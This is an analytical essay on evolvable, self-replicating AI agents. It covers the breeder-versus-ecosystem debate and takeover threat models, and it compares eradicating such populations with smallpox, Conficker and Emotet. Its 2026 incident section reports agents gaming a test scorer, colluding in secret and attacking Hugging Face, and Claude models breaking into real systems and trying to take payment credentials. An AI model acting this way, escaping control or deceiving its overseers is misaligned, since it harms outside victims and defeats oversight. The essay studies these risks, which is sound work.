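In what Müller and colleagues call the breeder scenario, people set the standard of success for AI systems and choose which versions to copy, as a farmer chooses which sheep to breed. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody chooses, and whatever survives and spreads in an open environment becomes common. Müller and colleagues consider the ecosystem scenario much more dangerous, and argue that selfish replication in it reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

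Programmers have bred software for decades. AutoML-Zero, an example cited in The Brighter Side of News, started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some of the main ideas of machine learning. A newer system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model modify it, tests the result on programming problems and builds on the versions that succeed. Because the agents write code, an improved agent may also be better at improving the next one. These systems mostly run in closed environments under human supervision.

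Müller and colleagues argue that breeding AI may not keep people in charge the way breeding livestock does. Farmers have selected cattle for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait helps an organism escape from a farm. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is the main advantage people have over the things they breed. Each successful round of selection could therefore make the next a little harder to control, even if no system ever leaves its developer's servers.

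If a more capable system tried to escape, its breeders would have a smaller advantage over it than a farmer has over a cow. Whether greater capability would also make a system more likely to try is a separate question, and critics have focused on it.

### Hendrycks's earlier argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a broader version of the case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that ordinary competition among companies and armed forces was already leading to this evolution. According to the summary in *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025), he argued that natural selection would then give AI systems drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources.

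The argument depends on AI systems meeting the conditions for natural selection, and in a loose sense they do. Models vary, developers build new ones from old ones, and some versions leave more descendants than others. Even Hendrycks's critics accept this. But wheat and racehorses meet the same conditions, so meeting them is little evidence of danger.

It also needs competition to be strong enough to override what developers would prefer. This is plausible, since a company that spends an extra year on safety may lose its customers to one that doesn't, whose model then becomes the ancestor of later ones. How often this happens is an empirical question that the general theory of evolution can't settle.

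The weakest step in the argument is from competition to selfishness. Biologists call a trait selfish if it spreads at the expense of others, which is not the same as a desire for power. People buy AI systems because they find them useful, so a system that openly pursued its own ends would probably sell badly, though one that only seemed obedient might sell very well. Market selection could therefore favour helpfulness, the appearance of helpfulness, or both, depending on how well customers can tell them apart.

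Hendrycks's conclusion fits an escaped population much better than a market. An agent that finds its own computing power has no developer to satisfy, and if it can make more copies of itself by taking resources than by earning them, its descendants will take them. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent systems reproducing without supervision could gravely endanger human societies, but they argue that a market with human buyers and developers isn't that kind of environment.

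### The case that AI is domesticated

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied to Müller and colleagues in a letter, *Domesticated, not feral* (July 2026). His longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that evolution comes in degrees and that what matters is who controls reproduction. People currently have that control, and they use it to select AI systems that are obedient, helpful and often annoyingly cautious. If a model behaves badly, its developer retrains it, so it leaves fewer descendants.

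He applies this to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues describe as edging towards an ecosystem. The system selects agents to reproduce by how well they fix software bugs and solve coding problems, which are tests that people chose. The agents don't reproduce on their own.

Müller and colleagues object that control isn't centralised, because anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners made separate choices, often without thinking about breeding, and produced domesticated crops and dogs. Having many breeders with different tastes might even make AI systems less likely to all develop in one dangerous direction. When a criminal selects a model for its skill at fraud, the resulting harm comes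 from the criminal's purpose. Boudry compares this to a tobacco company designing a more addictive cigarette.

Boudry's counterexample on ability is the chess computer. Programmers have selected chess programs for decades until no grandmaster can beat them, and they are no harder to switch off. He thinks a drive for dominance can come only from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. He also doubts that today's models deceive people in any sense that evolution would explain. They learned from human writing, and if someone puts a model in a story about a treacherous AI, it will continue the story.

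Boudry expects feral AI to emerge eventually, by accident or malice, and thinks it would be very hard to eliminate because clean-ups would select for copies that evade them. He doubts that it would end the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been adapting to each other for decades without a catastrophe, and a feral AI would face defenders who have well-behaved AI systems. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

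A commenter on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs, unlike wolves, descend from tame animals and keep many traits that people bred into them. An escaped AI agent would likewise start with the habits its developers had trained into it. Those habits would remain until selection removed them, and some might last a long time if they didn't reduce copying.

But domestication can fail. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, reports that domestication often makes organisms less fit for life in the wild, yet many escape and thrive there. House cats are a milder case. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry defines domestication as human control over reproduction and concedes that cats are only partly domesticated by that standard, since most choose their own mates. A tame species can therefore include populations that nobody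 controls, and one such population is enough to start an ecosystem scenario.

### The authors' answer

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even careful breeding can fail, because breeders can judge a complicated AI system only by what it does. This makes rare failures hard to find. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of 10,000. A developer who tests 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it happen, while ten million users with one conversation each will see it about 1,000 times. Dog breeders also judge by behaviour, but a rare fault in one dog affects only that dog and perhaps its puppies, while a fault in a model is present in every copy.

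This is their best point, and Boudry's reply about retraining doesn't fully answer it. Retraining selects against the bad behaviour that developers notice. As in Ofria's test, this can favour systems that don't behave badly or ones that do so only when nobody is checking. Developers have tools that Ofria's first test lacked, including records of real use and some ability to examine how a model works internally, so the outcome isn't certain.

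Experience with AI agents also counts against Boudry's claim that dominance-seeking must come from explicit programming or long blind evolution, at least if the claim covers behaviour as well as desire. ROME's cryptocurrency mining arose during ordinary training to succeed at tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet put its service out of reach because its instructions were to keep it running. Neither case required a desire for dominance or any natural selection. Chess programs avoid this problem mainly because their tasks give them no access to servers or money.

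Müller and colleagues are less convincing about how close the danger is. They write that AI systems have already replicated "without explicit prompting" and have performed "unauthorized self-copying" by exploiting flaws in computers. The first claim rests on the Fudan University study, but it describes a variant of the experiment, not the main test. The second rests on the Palisade Research experiments, in which the agents were following instructions. The studies are good evidence of what agents can do, but much weaker evidence of what they do unasked.

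They also treat it as alarming that Hendrycks and their own team share an "intuition" that regulators should act immediately. Agreement among experts is some evidence, but an appeal to intuition is strange in an article whose full title says that the threat is too grave to be left to intuition. They separately argue that regulators should act as a precaution before the evidence is complete.

Müller and colleagues warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the ancestors of the COVID-19 virus had evolved in wild animals for an immense time before infecting people, whereas AI has only been bred by humans. In their reply, Müller and colleagues agree about the evolution but say they meant that people knew the routes by which such diseases could emerge and could have regulated them more strictly. That is a reasonable comparison about policy, but in making it they give up the suggestion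 that evolution has prepared AI in a comparable way.

Both sides accept that blind evolution of AI agents would be dangerous, and Boudry supports outlawing self-replicating agents. They still disagree about whether breeding for ability weakens control, how soon a feral population might appear and how bad it would be. The boundary between breeding and blind evolution is also less clear than either side suggests. For example, an agent could run online scams and pay for its own copies with the proceeds. Victims would determine which copies succeed by deciding whom to trust with their money, but none of them would mean to help a fraudulent agent reproduce. Once the criminal who started it stops monitoring it, nobody is deliberately breeding the agents.

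It therefore seems more useful to ask whether someone reviews each new copy and can refuse it than whether people are involved somewhere. A developer's model passes this test easily and the scam agent fails it. Many open-weight models fall in between, because a person normally starts each copy but nobody can stop others from starting more. Rana and Singh (2026) similarly complain in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems needs measurable thresholds before regulators can use it.

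### Humans and AI as parts of one unit

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could become a major transition in evolution. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith used this term in a 1995 book for the few occasions when life reorganised itself at a deeper level, as when single cells gave rise to many-celled organisms. Brooks isn't persuaded that such a transition is under way. AI systems are becoming more complex and agents are starting to work in teams, but he points out in Open Forum that similar things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues themselves say that AI has not crossed the thresholds of self-maintenance and open-ended evolution.

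The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has proposed a different transition, in which AI joins with people instead of breaking away from them. Complex cells arose when two kinds of microbe joined and began to reproduce together. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that a person and an AI device could join in a similar way. The two would have to influence each other's behaviour continually, in ways that affected how many children the person had. They would also have to pass the partnership on. Rainey thinks this would take only a simple change in custom, in which people who have children copy the contents of their own AI devices to devices that the children inherit.

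Selection could then act on a person and an AI as a pair. If some combinations of people and AI helped families raise more surviving children, those combinations would become more common. Traits could spread because they helped the pair, even if they made either partner less able to live alone. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes Rainey's later work as a way to recognise when a pair has become a new individual. For that to happen, pairs would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so a person with a useful assistant is not yet part of one.

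This would be far slower than copying between computers. At 25 years per human generation, the 48 generations a variant needs to go from 1% to half of the population would take 1,200 years. But a child who inherited a parent's assistant would probably move its contents to a newer model within a few years, and might keep little except the memories. Rainey's requirements may be easy to meet once, but selection could do little unless they held for many generations.

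If they did hold, an AI that passed only from parent to child would spread poorly if it harmed the family's chances of having children, whereas a replicator that moves between strangers' machines can ruin one host and go on to the next. This protection would weaken if people could also copy the device's contents to anyone. A family that depended on its AI might also have no practical way to remove it, even if the AI had not escaped or deceived anyone. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* calls the idea, which Rainey has developed with Michael Hochberg, "still speculative".

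### Evolution outside the laboratory

Laboratory experiments have established that software can evolve. Barricelli's numbers, Tierra's parasites and Avida's organisms all changed through inherited variation and differences in reproduction. Avida experiments with hosts and parasites repeatedly produced more complex functions. In each case, researchers built the environment, including the rules for copying and mutation.

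Real networks provide a more limited example. The version of Code Red with working random numbers infected far more machines than the faulty version, so a heritable difference between two replicators led to very different numbers of copies. But the improvement presumably came from a programmer. Boudry mentions viruses that alter their own code to avoid detection, but a programmer has normally written the part that makes the alterations. These changes can help a virus survive without giving it new abilities. The examples show that selection acts on programs in the wild, but not that a line of programs has kept improving there without programmers.

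Neither side in the exchange makes that claim about AI agents. Boudry says that none of the systems Müller and colleagues discuss reproduces on its own in the wild. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but they worry that it could allow evolution to begin.

To show that selection had begun, investigators would need samples of an uncontrolled population from several dates. They would have to find an inherited difference that became more common, show that programs with it made more copies of themselves than programs without it, and rule out the possibility that a person was choosing or updating the programs. They would also have to rule out luck, since a useless variant can become common by being the first to reach a large, poorly defended network. This might be easier with agents that keep notes than with bacteria, because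 investigators could read the notes to see when a new instruction first appeared.

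## What harm an uncontrolled population could do

A population could survive for decades and still do very little damage. The damage depends mostly on what its members can do besides copy themselves, though copying alone is enough to cause the simplest kind of harm.

### Using up other people's computers

Every copy uses processor time, memory and electricity that somebody else has paid for. Enough copies can make other programs on those machines slow down or stop. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists this among the risks of uncontrolled copying, particularly when an agent ignores limits on the resources it may use. The Morris worm overloaded computers this way, although its author had not wanted to damage anything.

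The cost of the computing that the copies use depends on where they run. Anthropic estimates that two million hijacked home devices would have the combined output of about 40 H100 processors. At the rental prices in Palisade Research's study, that much computing would cost less than $4,000 a day, or about a fifth of a cent per device. The 13,000 data-centre copies in Palisade's simulation would use about 650 times as much computing.

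This harm draws attention, because anyone from whom a population takes enough to hurt has a reason to look for it. The home devices might escape notice for years, but largely because they would take almost nothing from their owners.

### NotPetya

In June 2017 a self-copying program called NotPetya wiped computers across Ukraine and, within hours, at companies around the world, including some in Russia. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

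The spread beyond Ukraine may have been a by-product, but the attackers wrote NotPetya to wipe data, so the $10 billion in damage came from a worm that ruins nearly every machine it reaches. An AI agent that did this to the machines it runs on would destroy its own hosts, so selection would tend to weed out such agents. An agent that depends on infected machines would more likely do damage by accident, for example by deleting files to make room for a model. This would usually cost far less per machine, though perhaps not if the machine belonged to a hospital.

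### The break-ins of 2026

AI agents did damage as a by-product of their work in 2026. On 8 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them later joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

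METR concludes that the agents attacked an outside company mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had got it. METR understands that OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that, according to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and exposed a limited amount of private data. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or the availability of services.

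The agents acted without authorisation, but they were not a self-sustaining population. They ran on machines that OpenAI could stop, and their numbers rose because OpenAI launched more batches on 10 and 11 July. Activity faded after many of the runs ended on 12 July. But OpenAI did not detect anything unusual until 19 July, so being able to stop the agents did not help during the attack.

One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Others blamed ordinary bad security. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, the Columbia computer scientist Vishal Misra says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and the barriers around them were extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company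 SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls it negligence. He may well be right, but a negligent company is also a likely source of an escaped population.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security exercises. The instructions said that the models had no Internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

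In one incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped after identifying it as unrelated to the exercise. The fourth incident, which Anthropic has examined less closely, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that Anthropic reached two of the first three victims, and that neither had noticed anything.

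Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real Internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation and blamed the models' recklessness and their habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran parts of Mythos 5's attack with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

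The incidents were smaller than OpenAI's in that each run involved a single agent working for 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination, no attempt to hide and no goal beyond the exercise. These agents were not self-sustaining either, because they ran on machines that their developer or its testing partner could stop.

### Crime that pays for the population's upkeep

Mythos 5 also needed a phone number to register an email address, a problem any self-supporting agent would face. To pay for one, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email service.

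An agent that could steal reliably would have more lasting effects, because what it stole would pay for more copies, which would steal more. Selection would favour the best thieves even if nobody had given the agents a criminal purpose.

Stealing computing power directly is simpler than stealing money to buy it. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, Google's security company Mandiant dealt with several cases in 2026 in which criminals ran up bills of more than $100,000 a day on victims' cloud and AI accounts. At the prices in Palisade's study, $100,000 a day would keep between 520 and 830 copies of Qwen3.5-122B running. The worst losses reached $1 million before the clean-up, enough to run that many copies for ten days. A population living this way would need a steady supply of new victims, which is probably its main weakness.

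In these cases, people stole the access and sold it to other people. Many security specialists expect human criminals to remain the larger problem. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the realistic near-term concern is criminals using AI agents to "accelerate familiar attack chains". A threat report from Anthropic (2026), covering December 2025 to August 2026, finds that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. Google's investigators found a criminal's server running software that discovered flaws and exploited them without supervision. The software also removed tools that rival attackers had left on the victims' machines.

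The record so far supports the specialists, since it documents many victims of criminals with AI tools and none of self-sustaining populations of AI agents. But a criminal could also start such a population. Air and colleagues point out that this would be easier than an escape by one of the most capable models, which would first have to get its own weights out or recreate them. The specialists' argument is therefore more about who is likely to release a harmful population than about whether one could exist.

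### Amodei's warning about the whole Internet

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much larger claim in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He imagined a more capable swarm of agents that behaved like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be capable of seizing the Internet "with a persistent botnet", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, at least twenty times the estimate for NotPetya.

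To cause this harm, the agents would have to break into many different kinds of machine, keep control of them while the owners tried to get them back, and interrupt something people depend on. Gulf News mentions electricity grids, water, transport and banks as possible targets.

Interrupting services might be the easiest harm for an uncontrolled population to do. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, made up of devices with hardly any computing power, flooded one company with traffic and made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many users for hours. In 2024 a security company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals without any attacker. People mostly fixed both problems within days. A population that came back after each repair would do more harm, especially to the schools, hospitals and water systems that can take years to patch their software.

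The weakest part of the claim is that it covers the "entire" Internet. Large companies run different systems from small ones and defend them much better, so a population that thrives on neglected routers may fail to spread at Google. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says an AI takeover of the Internet is unlikely any time soon because the most capable models need huge data centres to run. He also said the fear would feel more realistic if there were evidence that these models could replicate on other systems. Palisade had already published evidence of replication in May, but only for mid-sized open-weight models on easy targets, so it doesn't answer his point about the largest models.

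Escaped AI agents might also lack a motive to do harm. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, takes the prospect of escaped agents seriously, but he told the same reporters that an AI system might have no clear reason to attack a hospital. A criminal who wanted a ransom would have a reason, and a hostile government might too.

People may also suspect a takeover when there isn't one. When outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation authority and the bank JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that the causes appeared to be a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug. The secretary was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks.

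### A population waiting for a better model

A weak population might matter because it could become more dangerous. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes the company as expecting "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", some of them outside human control. Anthropic says this prediction goes beyond what its experiments show. It also expects slow replicators to be an early sign of faster ones.

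Suppose agents were running on a million neglected devices and doing little except copying themselves. If somebody then published a better model that fitted the same hardware, the agents could download it, as some of Palisade's agents did with their own weights. The population would become more capable overnight without breaking into any new machines. But better models have often been larger, and a television box with four gigabytes of memory can't hold most of them, so this depends on small models continuing to improve.

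A more capable agent could also join the population and direct it. The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence for this. According to METR, one agent with no official authority made itself a coordinator and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to it. Those agents all had much the same goals, though, and agents with different goals might have been less willing to follow it.

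Criminals already rent out botnets, and anyone who learned what sort of message the agents would trust could similarly give them new tasks. A criminal or a government might then prefer to leave the population running because it was useful to them.

### Competition for chips and energy

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that copy themselves, asks any AI model that reads it not to make itself evolve. It argues that evolving replicators become a species of their own, and that species compete for resources. It adds that nobody can say whether such a species would need the same things as people, but that the competition for chips and energy has "arguably" begun.

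Any competition for electricity is between people who want it for data centres and people who want it for something else. People would be competing with the replicating population itself if it took a growing share of electricity that nobody had decided to give it. That share would have to be very large before most people felt the effects. The 26,000 H100s in Palisade's scenario would draw about 18 megawatts before cooling, roughly what 15,000 American homes use.

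A population of replicating software would also depend on the people it was competing with, because chips wear out and software can't make new ones or keep a power station running. If it took so much electricity that factories and repair crews stopped working, it would soon start to shrink. This dependence would limit how far the population could crowd people out until machines could do that physical work, though it might not make machines kind, as Samuel Butler expected it would. Organisms that feed on sunlight or soil don't depend on industry, so their ecological harm could go much further.

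### Permanent loss of control

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A slow population running on old television boxes might fit that definition without making anyone much worse off. When people call loss of control a catastrophe, they usually mean that AI systems gain so much power that humans can no longer decide their own future.

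*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) assesses 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, such as deception, self-preservation and replication. Three of the researchers scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence as a whole "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. No study earned the top score for realism.

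Replication got the lower grade of "speculative" because the only two studies reviewed, a positive one from Fudan University and a negative one from the UK AI Security Institute, disagreed. Uuk and colleagues stopped collecting studies in August 2025, so their review doesn't include Palisade's experiments, the Toronto worm or any of the 2026 break-ins. If they gave Palisade's study the same score as Fudan's, replication would probably rise to "weakly plausible" under their rules. The break-ins would score higher on realism because the victims were real, but they provide little evidence about replication.

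Experimenters have shown agents copying themselves between prepared machines, and investigators have documented agents breaking into real organisations without being told to. But it is still an inference that one population could do both for months while people tried to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that AI systems could not yet combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world. The Singapore document, from August, also judged current abilities insufficient. Better evidence may be slow to arrive, as Uuk and colleagues doubt that anyone can test the most dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly. A realistic test of whether a population can escape control might let one escape.

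Their review also describes a useful scheme by Stix and colleagues, which separates how severe a loss of control is from how hard it is to interrupt. The scheme names three degrees but has no name for the fourth combination, slight harm that is very hard to interrupt. This may be the most likely outcome for an uncontrolled population.

| | Easy to interrupt | Hard to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| **Slight harm** | "Deviation", such as an agent that mines cryptocurrency until somebody stops it | No name; for example, a slow population on neglected home devices |
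| **Severe harm** | "Bounded loss of control", such as a destructive outbreak that ends once people patch their machines | "Strict loss of control", such as permanent rule by AI systems |

A population may need only a supply of badly protected devices to survive. To do severe harm, it would also need ability and access to important systems, and selection for spreading doesn't necessarily provide either. Doing only slight harm may even help a population last, because people are unlikely to spend a billion dollars to remove a nuisance that costs them a million.

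Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve the word "catastrophe" for harm on the scale of a tenth of the world's population, so even the losses Amodei fears would not necessarily count as one. They call a disaster existential if humanity can never recover from it.

Uuk and colleagues summarise an argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument has four premises. The first is that it is possible to build AI capable of this. The second is that somebody will build it, which Dung expects because any company or country that held back alone would be at too great a disadvantage. The third is that some of this AI will have goals its makers did not intend, because nobody knows how to prevent this reliably. The fourth is that AI with such goals will try to take power, because power would be useful for almost any goal.

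None of the four mentions self-copying. A self-sustaining population would make a takeover harder to reverse, but being self-sustaining wouldn't by itself make it able to take over or cause it to try. Amodei's larger warning, in an essay of January 2026, also leaves open whether an AI would try. He compared millions of copies of a future AI to a country of geniuses and wrote, as Fortune (2026) reports, that it would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world "if for some reason it chose to do so". The copies would also run in a vast data centre, which its owners could presumably switch off for as long as they controlled it.

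*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly independent systems. If someone released agents with instructions to seize power, the risk would no longer depend on Dung's last two premises, but the agents would still need to be able to seize power.

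## Whether a released digital population could be removed

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign, the disease still infected more than ten million people a year. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. So people can completely remove a widespread replicator, but smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication.

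### Why smallpox was removable

The smallpox vaccine was cheap, one dose protected people for years, and the freeze-dried version survived tropical heat. Cases were easy to find, because nearly everyone who caught the disease developed a distinctive rash, and few people passed it on before they looked ill. The virus had no hidden reservoir, because it infected only humans and survivors did not carry it afterwards. Governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, cooperated for more than a decade during the Cold War.

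Smallpox also spread slowly. About two weeks usually passed between one case and the next, so health workers could find a patient, vaccinate everyone nearby and stop the chain of infection. They brought R below 1 this way without vaccinating whole populations.

Even so, the smallpox virus still exists. In 1978 it killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England. One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still keep samples, and in 2014 scientists found forgotten vials of it in a storage room near Washington. Anyone can look up its genetic sequence.

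A software patch is arguably a better intervention than the smallpox vaccine, because it costs almost nothing to copy and permanently fixes a flaw. Digital replicators look much harder to remove than smallpox on the other conditions for eradication. An infected computer often shows no symptoms, a copy can sit on a disk for years without running, and a worm can cross borders that stop police and courts.

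### Conficker after its makers left

Conficker, a worm that infects Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. It also spread on USB sticks and by guessing weak passwords. Every day, each copy generated a list of domain names from the date and tried to contact them for instructions. Its makers needed to register only one of those names to control millions of machines.

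In early 2009, companies, researchers and domain registries formed the Conficker Working Group to stop this. They worked out the same lists in advance and blocked the names or registered them first. Copies that tried to contact a name the group had registered reached the defenders' own server, known as a sinkhole, which sent no commands and let them count the infected machines.

A later version of the worm used 50,000 domain names a day. SecurityWeek reports that the names were spread across 103 national registries, which generally had no formal relationship with ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. Local laws sometimes hindered blocking them. The containment effort described in ICANN's own review (2010) still held for nearly a year. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a US government-funded review, treats keeping the worm's makers from using their network as the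 working group's greatest achievement.

Cleaning the infected machines went much worse. About 6.5 million were infected when the group cut off the makers' control (Dark Reading, 2012). Microsoft counted 1.7 million at the end of 2011, and the worm was still spreading, mainly through weak or stolen passwords. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) still found nearly a million infected machines six years after the sinkhole began operating and long after the makers had abandoned the worm. The counts use different methods, so they show only roughly how fast the number fell.

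Jose Nazario, who led the clean-up, told Threatpost's *Conficker Working Group* that "we can't patch our way out of this". His team considered mailing the public millions of CDs that bundled a removal program with songs and game demos, so that people would put them in their computers, but rejected the idea.

Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole's records to compare countries. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. At that rate, 6.5 million infections would take about 34 years to fall below one. Some of the decline may have come from people buying new computers and upgrading Windows rather than from cleaning infected machines.

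Several countries, including Australia, Germany and Ireland, had set up national centres to help people clean their machines. The Register (2015) reported that researchers found no evidence that these centres made a difference. Much of the variation between countries came from broader conditions, such as how developed their computer networks were and how many people used unlicensed software, which often goes without updates.

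Asghari and colleagues suggest that some Internet providers may not have bothered with the clean-up because they no longer saw the worm as a threat. Suppression had worked well enough to weaken the case for eradication. But machines left infected with a harmless worm were presumably unprotected from harmful programs too, and about 284,000 of them also carried GameOver Zeus, which criminals used to steal from bank accounts.

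### Emotet comes back

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details, and its owners later sold other criminals access to the computers it had infected. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized its servers. The US Department of Justice put the number of infected computers at 1.6 million. Police then used Emotet's own update system to send these computers a file that uninstalled it on 25 April, a far more thorough clean-up than Conficker's.

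A new version of Emotet appeared that November on computers that another criminal network, TrickBot, had already infected. The police had removed most of the old copies, but people who still had the code could distribute it through TrickBot. A more thorough clean-up would not have prevented Emotet's return, because it did not depend on any of the old copies surviving.

The campaign against Retadup, a worm that mostly mined cryptocurrency, went better. Researchers at the security company Avast found a flaw in the way its copies communicated with their server, which was in France. In July 2019 the French gendarmerie replaced the server with one that sent every copy that contacted it an instruction to delete itself. The worm deleted itself from more than 850,000 computers without their owners doing anything, and it doesn't seem to have made a significant comeback. Copies on machines that never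 contacted the server presumably survived, so even this campaign may not have eradicated the worm completely.

The police could clean up both Emotet and Retadup because the makers had built a way to command every copy. A replicator with no central server is harder to remove this way, but its copies can still share a weakness. Copies of GameOver Zeus passed orders directly to one another, so they needed a way to find each other. In June 2014 the FBI and its partners sent the copies false contact lists, which made them connect to the investigators' machines instead. This would not work against copies that neither took orders nor contacted one another.

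### What makes AI agents harder to remove

Air and colleagues note that defenders can't contain a self-spreading agent by acting at a single point, because "every copy must be disabled". The Korea Times reports that Anthropic made the same point about its hypothetical network of television boxes, which would have "no centralized point to shut off". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, agrees that such a system might be difficult to contain, according to Geo News.

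An agent that copies only its personality files can be shut off centrally if it relies on one commercial provider. It could avoid this by moving between providers, or stop needing them by running an open-weight model itself. Open-weight models have usually lagged behind the best commercial ones, so this change would probably make the agent somewhat less capable.

Stored weights could restart a digital population after every running copy had been deleted, whereas smallpox had no such reservoir outside a few freezers. A file on an unplugged disk uses no electricity, sends no traffic and does not appear in Internet scans. Open-weight models are also kept on public websites and on the computers of many lawful users. Deleting an agent from every machine it had broken into would leave those files untouched, and deleting them too would mean taking away those users' property.

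Besides the weights, a replicator needs a program that connects the model to its tools and an instruction to spread. Both are small and easy to keep. Air and colleagues have published the set-up for their experiments, including the prompts, so that others can check the results. This is good scientific practice, and it also means a working description of a simple replicator is already public.

Adaptation weakens the main advantage defenders have had over worms. Conficker used one flaw, so one patch protected a computer from that route of infection. An AI-driven worm can look for a different flaw in each machine. Clark reports that the University of Toronto's prototype found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in about 53% of those cases, and copied itself after 88% of the successful exploits. Its overall success rate was therefore about 37% (0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88).

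The same multiplication also helps defenders. If better security cut the middle figure from 53% to 10%, the overall rate would fall to 7%, assuming the worm did everything else as well as before. To bring R below 1, defenders have to make attacks fail more often on most of the machines a worm can reach, but they don't have to foresee every attack. The first improvement might not be enough, though, because copies that survived by attacking in an unusual way would leave more successors.

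Cooperation is also likely to be difficult. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents operating across the open Internet with no central authority. An organisation that puts an agent there loses much of its control over what happens next, because the agent deals with machines and other agents that belong to somebody else. If copies spread to 40 countries, removing them would require someone in each country with the authority and willingness to act.

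### What makes them easier to remove

A capable AI model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and security experts told Live Science that moving that much data around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. One of them, Jeff Watkins, said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present because it needs so much computing power.

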